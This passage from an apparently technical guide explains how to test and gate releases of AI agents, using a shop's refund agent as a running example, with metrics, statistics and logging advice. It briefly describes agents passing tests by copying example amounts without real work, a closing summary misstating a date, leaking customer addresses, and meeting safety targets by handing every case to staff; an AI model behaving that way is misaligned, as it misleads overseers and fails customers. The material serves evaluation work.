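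In one of their tasks, for example, the agent had to record a client company called Arcturus Digital in an accounting program, then attach invoices and a payment to it. It filled in the contact person's name as well as the company's, so the program created a customer called Elena Vasquez. The agent therefore failed the checkpoint for the customer, worth 1 point out of 33. It also failed four later checkpoints, worth another 9 points, because they looked for records under the company's name. The agent had checked the customer's balance, found the expected $55,000 and concluded that everything was in order.

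A milestone score can therefore count one error several times. The shop can reduce this by recording which checkpoints depend on which, and reporting the first failure separately from the failures it causes. Every model also passed fewer late checkpoints than early ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this decline to a limitation of current agents, but late checkpoints depend on more earlier work, so they would fail more often even if agents worked equally well throughout.

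Partial credit is better for diagnosis than for deciding whether an agent is good enough. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16 points out of 20, and its one real mistake was a bill dated 19 March instead of 20 March. It noticed the error at step 124 and planned to correct it, but the date stayed wrong, and its closing summary gave it as 20 March. In the kettle task, an agent that refunds £30 to the customer's card but forgets the £10 voucher passes most of the milestones, but the customer is still owed £10.

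### Tool errors, effort and recovery

The main errors in a tool call are choosing the wrong tool, such as issuing a refund instead of looking up the policy, and giving the right tool the wrong arguments, such as refunding £400 for a £40 kettle. Better tool descriptions may fix the first error, while a limit in the scaffold can stop an excessive refund. Code can count calls to nonexistent tools and arguments that violate the schema. Detecting a valid call that is wrong for the customer is harder and requires a rule, an expected final state or a judge.

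*AgentLens* uses a language model to score tool use separately from the end result and from compliance with the user's instructions. It also records cost, response time, the reason a run ended and the success rate of each tool. Across 15 systems, the tool-use score correlated at only 0.40 with the automatic checks, so it probably adds information. Two other scores, for behavioural faults and for how pleasant the agent is to work with, correlated at 0.96 with each other, so a team could drop one and lose little.

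Grading individual steps becomes less reliable as runs get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models graded each step of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of runs, their ability to find the first wrong step fell more than their ability to grade steps in general. They also had trouble telling useful exploration from wasted effort.

The number of steps an agent takes is hard to interpret on its own. On SaaS-Bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash took 324 steps on average and earned 23.3% of the credit, while Claude Opus 4.7 took 175 and earned 43.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also earned 23.3% but took only 155 steps, which Shi and colleagues attribute to giving up early. They therefore divide the number of steps by the number of checkpoints passed. The shop could likewise measure steps, cost and time per successful refund. It should also look at the longest runs, because an agent that occasionally loops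 for 200 steps can still have a reasonable average.

To measure recovery, a tester makes a tool fail on purpose and checks what the agent does next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which detection depended on the kind of fault: agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. Agents may also be worse at catching their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which they were better at recognising external errors than at detecting and repairing their own.

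For a refund agent, the most expensive fault may be a lost reply. The payment service refunds the £30, but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent tries again. In one benchmark cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Conventional software prevents this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The same method works for agents, and in another benchmark it cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. But an agent may word its second request differently, so a key computed from the request's text may not match. The scaffold should build the key from details that stay the same, such as the order number and the payment method. To test this, an evaluator can drop the confirmation, let the agent continue and check that the database contains exactly one refund to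 the card.

Pan and colleagues add measures from reliability engineering, including the time an agent or its operators take to detect a failure, the time to recover from it, and the share of failed actions they can reverse.

### Consistency of outcome, path and resources

The fullest set of measures comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that engineers can't yet apply this definition directly to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will face or what conditions it must work under. They instead define twelve measures, grouped under four qualities that recur in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries: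 consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of a task end the same way. If *T* is the number of tasks and *p*<sub>t</sub> the share of runs of task *t* that succeed, then:

*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> (2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1)²

An earlier preprint stated this calculation incorrectly, and the version published at ICML 2026 corrects it. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. An agent that never completes a task therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the measure is informative only alongside a success rate. In contrast, pass^k is high only when an agent succeeds consistently.

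The shop's agent has a true *C*<sub>out</sub> of 0.5 because half its tasks score 1 and the other half score 0, but with five runs per task the formula gives 0.6 on average. The agent succeeds half the time on the tasks that should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and sometimes four or five will succeed by luck. To remove this excess, the shop can take the share of pairs of runs that have the same outcome for each task, double it and subtract 1.

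Path consistency has two versions. Both compare every pair of runs of a task and average the results:

*C*<sub>traj</sub><sup>d</sup> = 1 − average JSD between action frequencies

*C*<sub>traj</sub><sup>s</sup> = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two runs is 0 when they use the same types of action in the same proportions. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 when they have no types of action in common. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other.

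Suppose an agent searches for the order, reads the policy and then issues a refund in one run, but reads the policy before searching for the order in another. Each action makes up a third of each run, so the divergence is 0 and the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions across three positions, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Suppose a third run goes "search, refund" and never reads the policy. It is one deletion away from the first run, so its sequence score against that run is two thirds. Its frequency score is 0.81. The overall measure averages the two scores, which gives 0.74 for the run that skips the policy and 0.67 for the harmless change of order. Path consistency can show that an agent works differently from one run to the next, but not which differences matter. It also compares types of action, so a refund of £40 and one of £400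 count as the same.

Resource consistency covers cost, time and the number of calls. For each resource, the standard deviation across runs divided by the mean gives the coefficient of variation, CV, and the score is:

*C*<sub>res</sub> = exp(−average CV)

If the standard deviation is half the mean for each resource, the score is e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues calculate this score from successful runs only, so that runs that fail quickly don't distort it. The overall consistency score is the plain average of the outcome, path and resource scores.

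### Robustness and stated confidence

A robustness score compares accuracy under changed conditions with accuracy under normal ones:

*R* = min(accuracy with the change / normal accuracy, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues compute this score separately for tool faults, for changes in the environment such as renamed fields and different date formats, and for reworded instructions. If rewording lowers the shop's success rate from 75% to 60%, the score is 60/75, or 0.8. When a change makes no real difference, chance will still raise accuracy in some tests and lower it in others. Capping the score at 1 discards the increases, so the average falls slightly below 1.

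Predictability concerns whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100%, and the evaluator sorts the tasks into bands of similar confidence. Calibration subtracts from 1 the average gap between confidence and success, weighted by the number of tasks in each band:

*P*<sub>cal</sub> = 1 − Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) |success rate in band *b* − average confidence in band *b*|

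Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier measure combines the two. It takes the squared difference between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and subtracts the average from 1. Three versions of the shop's agent, all with a 75% success rate, would score as follows (ties in confidence count as half):

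| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 75% on every task | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 100% on simple tasks, 50% on complicated ones | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use its confidence to choose which refunds staff should check. With the third agent, staff can check only the refunds where it reports 50% confidence.

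### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 general-assistant questions from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit removed the faulty ones. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it. Further runs used five rewordings of each task, moderate changes to data formats and tool interfaces, and faults injected into tool calls with a probability of 0.2.

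Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in different orders. Some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others, while most scored near the maximum for handling faults and changes to the environment.

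The flat trend in consistency is partly due to how *C*<sub>out</sub> measures it. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time is more useful, but its *C*<sub>out</sub> on that task falls from 1 to 0. The same effect may help explain why some models were more consistent on harder tasks, which they nearly always failed.

The high scores on faults also need careful interpretation. In the published outline of the code, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent receives an error. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent rather than 20%. An agent making ten calls would see no faults in about four out of five runs. Most of the faults were explicit errors such as timeouts, which agents handle better than plausible but wrong values.

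Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Claude models. But on τ-bench every agent remained severely overconfident, and for most agents, setting aside low-confidence answers improved accuracy no more than setting aside random ones. τ-bench is closer to the shop's work than the other benchmark is, so the shop should test its agent's stated confidence on its own refund tasks before using that confidence to decide which cases go to staff.

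The study used one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 airline tasks. The researchers also caution that temperature 0 may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The effect may be small, since the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied about as much at temperature 0 as at higher temperatures.

### Whether capable agents need separate measures

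Two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, and an agent may do well on a benchmark but badly when the same requests are reworded. One objection is that reliability will follow as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is also consistent and can safely claim complete confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks, and that developers keep making harder tasks.

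For outcome consistency, the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent with 75% accuracy can have a *C*<sub>out</sub> anywhere from 0.25 to 1, but at 95% the lowest possible value is 0.81. An agent's success rate therefore becomes a better guide to its consistency as the agent improves, but it doesn't show how the agent will respond to a lost payment confirmation or how serious its remaining failures will be.

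A second objection is that variety can be good. A brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and an agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues reply that teams can change the weights or leave out measures that conflict with their goals. They also suggest treating path consistency as a diagnostic where flexibility is useful. This last approach suits the refund agent, which may search and read in either order.

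If a team combines several measures into one score, it can make almost any agent look reliable by choosing the weights after seeing the results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each one before the runs begin.

### Rare and severe violations

To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o examine each run for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change or a wrong refund. Compliance, *S*<sub>comp</sub>, is the share of tasks with no violation. Each task with a violation receives the weight *w* of its worst one, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The harm score covers only those tasks:

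*S*<sub>harm</sub> = 1 − average *w* among tasks with a violation

The two scores combine into a measure of risk, the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity:

*R*<sub>saf</sub> = 1 − (1 − *S*<sub>comp</sub>)(1 − *S*<sub>harm</sub>)

The weights involve judgement. The instructions given to GPT-4o rate exposure of personal data as high severity, 6 to 8 out of 10, but the conversion to weights treats every score in that range as medium. A shop that considers such a leak unacceptable should set its own weights.

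Recent models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Severe violations were rare, but five runs of 26 tasks make only 130 trials. Even if the trials were independent and a model committed no severe violations in any of them, its true rate of severe violations could be as high as about 2%.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and deliberately excludes safety. Suppose the shop's agent scores 0.80 on each of those three and a perfect 1 on safety. If safety were included, the average would be 0.85. After an update, the agent starts revealing another customer's address in 1% of conversations, and the shop gives this violation the full weight of 1. The safety score falls to 0.99 and the four-part average to 0.8475, too small a change to notice among the ordinary differences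 between runs.

Even the safety score can hide a severe fault like this one. An agent that commits a minor violation, weighted 0.25, in 4% of conversations also scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a severe violation, weighted 1, in 1% of them. Pan and colleagues warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, which is when an average is least informative. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. The shop should count severe violations separately, report the number of trials alongside the count, and set a limit that no improvement in tone, speed or cost can offset.

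## Deciding whether a change has made the agent worse

Suppose the shop edits one sentence of its agent's instructions and wants to know whether the agent still handles refunds as well as before. The shop can't require every test to pass, as it would in a conventional pipeline, because some of the agent's tests fail by chance even when nothing has changed.

### Why the usual release gate fails

A much better agent than the shop's might pass each of 100 tests 98% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all 100 with probability 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%. The gate therefore blocks this agent about 87% of the time even if nobody has changed it, and developers soon learn to ignore the gate.

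Many teams would respond by retrying each failed test once. A test then fails only if two attempts in a row fail, so the unchanged agent passes all 100 tests with probability (1 − 0.02²)<sup>100</sup>, or 96%. But if a bad edit lowers the success rate of one test from 98% to 80%, that test still passes with probability 1 − 0.2², or 96%. The gate therefore rarely blocks the release, even though customers with that problem now see ten times as many failures.

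A threshold on repeated runs uses more of the evidence. In Red Hat's guide, each query runs eight times and passes if at least 85% of the runs select the right tools, which means seven out of eight. An agent that selects the right tools 90% of the time reaches seven or more in only 81% of cases, so each such query raises a false alarm about one night in five. An agent at 75% still passes 37% of the time. Red Hat suggests starting with thresholds 5 to 10% below the target, and treats a false-failure rate above about 5% as a sign that they are too strict. If the shop accepted six out of eight, false alarms at 90% would fall to 4%, but an agent at 75% would pass 68% of the time, so eight runs are too few to tell the two agents apart reliably.

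*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which describes a method for specifying and testing business agents, proposes gates based on pass^k. In its example, all cases that test a safety rule and 95% of those that test ordinary quality must pass all *k* trials. With five trials per case, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time on every case would pass all five on only about 90% of cases, so it would usually miss the quality target even if it had not changed. The method also compares the new version with the current one before release, which is the better way to detect a change.

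### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The simplest way to compare two versions of an agent is to list the tasks that changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that proposes one revised version of an agent at a time and accepts it if it fixes failing tasks without breaking many others. On a set of tool-use tasks, the pipeline accepted a version with 38 fixes and 4 new failures. It rejected another with 42 fixes and 28 new failures, although the total score would have risen. On web-browsing tasks, removing this acceptance rule raised the final test score from 34.2% to 35.0%, but it also raised the rate of new failures along the way from 3.1% to 14.8%.

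Zhang's gate compares one result per task before the change with one after, without accounting for chance. Even without a change, the shop's agent has about six new failures from one run to the next, so a limit of five would reject it about 60% of the time. Fewer than 1% of passing tasks began to fail in the versions that Zhang's pipeline accepted on the tool-use tasks, so those results must have been much steadier than the shop's.

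With several trials per task, the shop can compare the difference in scores with what chance would produce. If both versions attempt the same *M* tasks *N* times each, and ρ is again the true success rate on a task, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(2 × average of ρ(1 − ρ) / (*MN*))

The average of ρ(1 − ρ) is 0.125 for the shop's agent, so with 50 tasks and five trials the standard error of the change is 3.2 percentage points. Suppose the old version scores 75% and the new one 70%. The 95% interval for the change is −5 ± 6.2 points, or about −11 to +1. The result is inconclusive because the edit may have done serious damage or none at all.

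This calculation treats the tasks as fixed and assumes independent trials and similar within-task variance in both versions. If the edit had made the agent succeed only half the time on five tasks it had passed reliably, the new version's results would vary more and the interval would be slightly wider.

Both versions should run on the same tasks because some tasks are much harder than others. If the shop tested each version on its own random set of 50 tasks, the standard error would be 5.9 points. The two versions should also run on the same days, in mixed order. Reusing last month's results for the old version would halve the cost, but any change in the hosted model or the tools since then would look like an effect of the edit.

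The number of trials needed for an 80% chance of detecting a loss, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

*N* = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the score from a single run through the suite, and δ is the loss to detect. The shop's σ is 5 points, so detecting a 5-point loss takes about 16 trials of each task per version, or 1,600 conversations in total. Detecting half that loss would take four times as many. Bjarnason and colleagues found that σ was typically 1.5 points on their 500 coding tasks. They estimate that detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per version and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, and they warn that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

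Running each task once detects only large changes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates the limits for a comparison on 60 tasks. Only tasks whose result changed provide evidence. If five tasks changed, all in the same direction, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six changed tasks, or 10 percentage points. An improvement that fixed 5% of tasks would reach significance only 7.9% of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require 157 tasks. Random flips in both directions, like those of the shop's agent, would make detection even harder.

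Sample-size formulas like these are reasonably accurate on real data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports testing the formula on three pairs of language models from a public leaderboard, with gaps of 6 to 10 points. The target was 80% power, and repeated sampling showed actual power of 80 to 83%. The models answered single questions, so the results did not include the noise of a long agent run. For one closely matched pair, the difference was significant under one standard test (*p* = 0.049) but not under another (*p* = 0.054), so a team should choose its test before it sees the results.

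A fall in the average doesn't identify the tasks responsible. To find them, the shop can take each task that went from passing to failing and run 20 fresh trials of it on each version. It should judge those tasks on the fresh trials alone, because it selected them for having failed and some of those failures were due to chance.

### Looking for harm or ruling it out

A gate can release a new version unless the test shows harm, or only if the test rules out any loss larger than a chosen margin. Statisticians call the second approach a non-inferiority test. The shop's interval of −11 to +1 includes zero, so the first gate would release the new version. With a margin of 5 points, the second would block it, because a loss of 11 points is still plausible.

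A gate that blocks a change only when tests show harm is easier to pass with weak testing, since fewer trials give a wider interval that is more likely to include zero. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example with a true loss of 20 points, a margin of 5 and a standard error of 10. This gate releases the worse model 56% of the time, while a gate that requires tests to rule out harm releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

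They also simulated a model evaluated on 32 separate groups of cases, one of which had got worse by a tenth more than the margin. The first gate released the model in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. Hardly any test for harm could have caught a loss so close to the margin, so the 56% in the first example is a fairer guide to ordinary practice. However, in their experiments on a public set of digits, the stricter gate kept the old model in every run, even when the new one had higher average accuracy, because there was too little data to rule out a loss.

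If the shop sets a margin of 5 points, it can reach one of three verdicts. The version passes if the whole interval lies above −5. Otherwise, it fails if the whole interval lies below zero. Any other result is undecided.

| 95% interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| −4 to +2 points | Pass |
| −4 to −1 | Pass, with a small real loss |
| −9 to −1 | Fail |
| −11 to +1 | Undecided |

While the result is undecided, the shop keeps the old version and can either run more trials or drop the change. With 16 trials per task, a version exactly as good as the old one has an 80% chance of passing. A version whose true score is 2 points lower would need 44 trials per task for the same chance, because it is closer to the margin.

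The shop has to choose the margin before it sees the results, and the choice is a business decision. With 2,000 refund requests a week, a 5-point loss means about 100 more failures a week, or £200 of staff time at £2 each. Small losses can also add up, since five releases that each lose 3 points could all pass and leave the agent 15 points worse. An occasional comparison with a version from several months ago would reveal this.

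### Many measures and many attempts

The shop also wants to compare cost, speed, tone and success on each type of refund. If it checks 20 independent measures for harm at the 5% level, an unchanged agent will trigger at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Holm's correction reduces this to 5%. It sorts the measures by *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. To count as a sign of harm, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on.

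The correction makes real harm harder to detect, so a gate that releases any version without statistically significant harm becomes more lenient as the shop adds measures. Zhang and colleagues show that a gate doesn't need the correction if the tests must rule out a loss beyond the margin on every measure. A harmful version would then have to pass on the measure it had damaged, which happens at most 5% of the time if each test has a 5% error rate. But requiring a pass on every measure also blocks more harmless versions. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing on each of ten independent measures, it passes on all ten only 11% of the time. The shop should apply this requirement only to the few measures that would make it cancel a release, and use the others for diagnosis.

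Serious faults still need their own measures. Song gives the example of a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance rule. Song also counts avoidable refusals separately. Otherwise, an agent could meet every safety target by passing all its cases to staff.

Repeated attempts to pass the gate create a similar problem. If a developer rewrites a prompt ten times, each version is harmful, and the gate wrongly passes 5% of harmful versions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a search through 100 harmful candidates with no correction for repeated testing led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% when they divided the permitted error rate among the candidates.

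The developer may also tune the prompt to the test tasks until it works on those and little else. Song therefore keeps some cases back for release tests. If a developer reads one of these cases to debug a change, that case moves to the ordinary suite and a new one replaces it.

An LLM judge that makes different errors on each version of the agent can also distort the comparison. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) checks for this directly by classifying pairs of agents as better, worse or inconclusive, once from the judge's verdicts and once from reference labels, and comparing the decisions.

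### Stopping a test early

If an agent fails its first ten trials, there is little point in running 40 more. But a team that checks an ordinary significance test after every batch and stops at the first significant result will raise too many false alarms. With five equally spaced checks at the 5% level, the false alarm rate is about 14%.

A sequential test allows for these repeated checks. The best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), dates from a 1945 paper by the statistician Abraham Wald. Suppose the shop wants to know whether its agent still handles simple refunds 95% of the time or has fallen to 80%, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The test keeps a running ratio of how likely the results are at 95% to how likely they are at 80%:

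1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. Each success multiplies it by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875.
3. Each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.
4. If the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, the agent passes.
5. If the ratio falls to 1/19, the agent fails.

The agent passes after 18 successes in a row, which bring the ratio to 22, and fails after three failures in a row, which bring it to 1/64. A single failure cancels about eight successes, so an agent that fails once needs 26 successes in total to pass. On average, the test takes roughly 28 trials if the true success rate is 95% and 19 if it is 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 50 for the same error rates.

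According to *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026), no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average than this one when the agent's true rate is one of the two the test is designed to distinguish. An agent whose true rate is between the two, such as 90%, could get either verdict and would typically need more trials, so the shop needs to set a maximum, after which the result is undecided. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes newer methods that remain valid whenever the team stops, which suits a team whose budget may run out halfway.

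The order of the tasks also matters. If the shop ran its 25 simple tasks first, the agent would succeed 18 times in a row and pass before it reached any voucher refunds, although its overall success rate is 75%. The shop must draw tasks at random or run a separate test for each group. This form of the SPRT compares the agent with fixed rates, so it doesn't replace a comparison between versions.

### AgentAssay and its claimed savings

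*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines many of these ideas in an open-source tool for regression testing. The tool runs each scenario repeatedly and uses confidence intervals to return a pass, a fail or an inconclusive verdict. It uses an SPRT to stop early and applies Holm's correction across scenarios. A pass allows deployment if the tests also cover enough of the agent's behaviour, a fail blocks deployment, and an inconclusive result goes to a person.

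AgentAssay's rule for reporting regressions is weaker than Bhardwaj claims. The tool reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed loss is at least δ, the smallest loss the team cares about. If the true loss is exactly δ, the observed loss will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the tool will fail only about half of such versions, rather than the 90% given by Bhardwaj's theorem at the settings used in the experiments. Most of the others would get an inconclusive result, so a person would still review them.

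AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, including how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its output was and what it cost. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two versions. This can reveal a change in behaviour before the success rate changes, for example if the agent starts looking up every order twice. It doesn't show whether the change is harmful, since an agent that issues the same refund in fewer steps will also have a different fingerprint.

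Bhardwaj tested the tool in 7,605 trials with five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), at a total cost of $227. The comparison of testing methods used four of the models:

| Method | Average trials per check | Reported saving | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | – | 0% |
| SPRT | 22 | 78% | 0% |
| SPRT with fingerprints | 20 | 80% | 86% |
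| Full system | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The experiments give little support for these claims. The agents passed every trial, so the SPRT always stopped after 22 successes. The 78% saving follows arithmetically when an agent never fails, and an agent like the shop's would need more trials.

Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions, and experiments that do so were still in preparation. The detection rates therefore measure sensitivity to shifts in behaviour. The paper describes no deliberate change to the agents for the fingerprints to detect, so some or all of the 86% could be false alarms. The text also gives different figures from the table, including 79% for fingerprints and 98% for the full system.

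The 100% saving comes from analysing stored runs instead of making new ones. This works for tasks such as checking past conversations for broken rules. But stored runs of the old version can't show how a new version behaves, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that regression tests need new runs. The trials were also short, averaging about 100 to 560 tokens depending on the model, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of testing agents that take dozens of steps. The three verdicts and early stopping use established statistical methods and are worth adopting, but the evidence doesn't yet show that AgentAssay catches real regressions at the claimed cost.

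### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test suite. A capability suite contains tasks the agent often fails, so developers can see whether they are making progress. A regression suite contains tasks the agent should already handle, with a pass rate close to 100%, and a drop in that rate is a sign that something has broken. When an agent becomes reliable at a capability task, developers can move the task to the regression suite.

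The shop's 25 simple tasks belong in a regression suite and its 25 unreliable ones in a capability suite. Separating them makes small losses much easier to detect. Suppose the success rate on the simple tasks falls from 100% to 95%. If the shop runs each task five times, it has a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure. A 5-point fall on the unreliable tasks would be hard to distinguish from chance variation, because the standard error of the before-and-after comparison is 6.3 points.

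A task should move to the regression suite only after a long run of passes. An agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task will pass five trials out of five about a third of the time. If the shop moves the task on that evidence, the agent will soon fail it, and developers will look for a regression that never happened. A run of 29 straight passes is safer evidence, because even an agent with a 90% success rate would rarely achieve it.

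Song adds a case to the regression suite for every production failure the team fixes. A team may update or retire an obsolete case after a review, but may never drop a failing one so that a release can pass. Every new case adds to the cost of each later run, so reviews also need to remove duplicates.

### A testing schedule and what it costs

Few teams can afford the full comparison after every edit, so the amount of testing should depend on what has changed. Where Red Hat runs its behavioural tests nightly, Song runs 5 to 15% of the cases before each change enters the main code. This smaller set includes every safety case, every case for the behaviour under modification, earlier regressions and a sample of routine requests. The shop could combine the two approaches as follows, at £0.20 per conversation:

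| When | What to run | Conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every commit | Exact tests of the tools, scaffold and graders | None | Computing time only |
| Each prompt or tool change | 10 tasks that normally pass, five trials each | 50 | £10 |
| Every night | The 25 regression tasks, five trials each | 125 | £25 |
| Before a release or model upgrade | All 50 tasks, 16 trials each, old and new versions | 1,600 | £320 |

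The exact tests can include past incidents. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's run at each point where chance or the outside world can affect it, such as a model response or a tool result. A developer can then replay some of those points from the record and run the rest live with new code. If the shop's scaffold once issued a refund twice after a lost confirmation, the test can feed it the same recorded model responses and check that the new code issues only one refund. A full replay makes no model calls and gives the same result every time. In the paper's benchmark, the tests failed on faulty code and passed on corrected and harmless versions for all six recorded incidents, but six incidents is a small sample and the model was simulated. A recorded response can't show how the model would react to a new prompt, so a prompt edit still needs live trials.

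The small suite can catch a serious mistake. If an edit makes one of its ten tasks fail half the time, five trials of that task have a 97% chance of showing at least one failure. The suite will also raise false alarms, because even if every task succeeds 99% of the time, about 40% of 50-trial runs will include a failure. When a task fails, the shop can continue its trials as a sequential test, which, unlike an ordinary retry, still counts the failure. After four passes and one failure, the task needs 22 more passes in a row to meet the 95% standard, at a cost of £4.40.

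A team might also try to save money by running the tests on a cheaper model. Bhardwaj proposes this when the two models behave similarly, alongside some trials on the real model. Song advises against it because models differ in how well they follow particular instructions. Song's advice is safer for a prompt edit, since the shop wants to measure the edit's effect on the real model. The shop can save money on the tools instead. Song replaces them with stand-ins that match each call by its arguments and the current state of the session, so the test still works if the agent reads the policy before looking up the order.

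The full comparison matters most when the model changes. Song treats a provider's forced move to a new model as a release, even if the shop's code stays the same. The shop can't respond to an undecided result by keeping the old model, because the provider is about to withdraw it. The shop therefore needs to start the comparison while both models are still available, to leave time to adjust its instructions, try another model or have staff take over the kinds of refund that the new model handles worse.

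## Checking scores against the log of what the agent did

A release gate counts passes and failures, but an agent can pass without doing the work. Suppose the shop's standing instructions contain a worked example in which £30 goes back to a card and £10 to a gift voucher. Those amounts are also correct for the kettle task, so an agent could copy them without looking up how the customer had paid. The trial would pass, but a customer who had paid £25 by card and £15 by voucher would get the wrong refund. The shop has to examine the logs to find out whether any passes happened this way.

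### What a log must contain

When an ordinary program crashes, it usually prints a stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress and the line of code each had reached. Developers can often find the fault directly from this. Stack traces are also useful for the agent's scaffold, which is ordinary code. But the copied refund causes no crash, and no line of code is wrong. The mistake is in the model's output, and to find it, someone has to compare the agent's actions with the information available to it at the time. A passing score has to be checked the same way.

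Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into the agent's inputs, its execution and its outputs. They include the grader's instructions and decision because graders make mistakes too. For another person to reconstruct a trial of the kettle task, the log needs these parts:

| Part | In the kettle trial | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The customer's messages, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions | Could the agent have copied the amounts? |
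| Versions and settings | Model, scaffold, prompt and task versions, temperature, date | Did another trial test the same agent? |
| Actions | Every message and tool call, with its arguments, in order | Did the postcode check come before the refund? |
| Tool results | The order record, the policy text and any errors | Had the agent seen how the customer paid? |
| Final state | The refunds in the database and the reason the trial ended | Did the money go to the right place? |
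| Grading | The grader's version, input and decision, and any later correction | Was the verdict right? |

A model's name may not identify its version. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports that the hosting company Together AI switched to a newer release of DeepSeek R1 without changing the name developers used to request the model. Two logs with the same model name could therefore come from different versions, and the date of each run can help identify which one was used.

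Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves much of this information automatically. When someone corrects a score, Inspect also keeps the original value and records the editor's name and reason, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. By default, however, it stores the raw request and response only for failed calls and the first few calls to each model. A team that needs the exact text of every call must change that setting.

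*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly record inputs, results and timings, but less often the agent's reasoning or permissions. If the shop's log shows a £150 refund but not whether a manager approved it, nobody can tell whether the agent broke the £100 limit.

### From a question to a checked count

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question and narrowing it step by step until it specifies definite conditions. The shop might start by asking whether its agent ever cheats, and end by asking whether the refund amounts on voucher tasks came from the order record. The evidence it needs depends on what it wants to show. One confirmed case is enough to show that an agent can delete a database, but a claim that copying explains the agent's success rate requires reliable estimates of both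 false alarms and missed cases.

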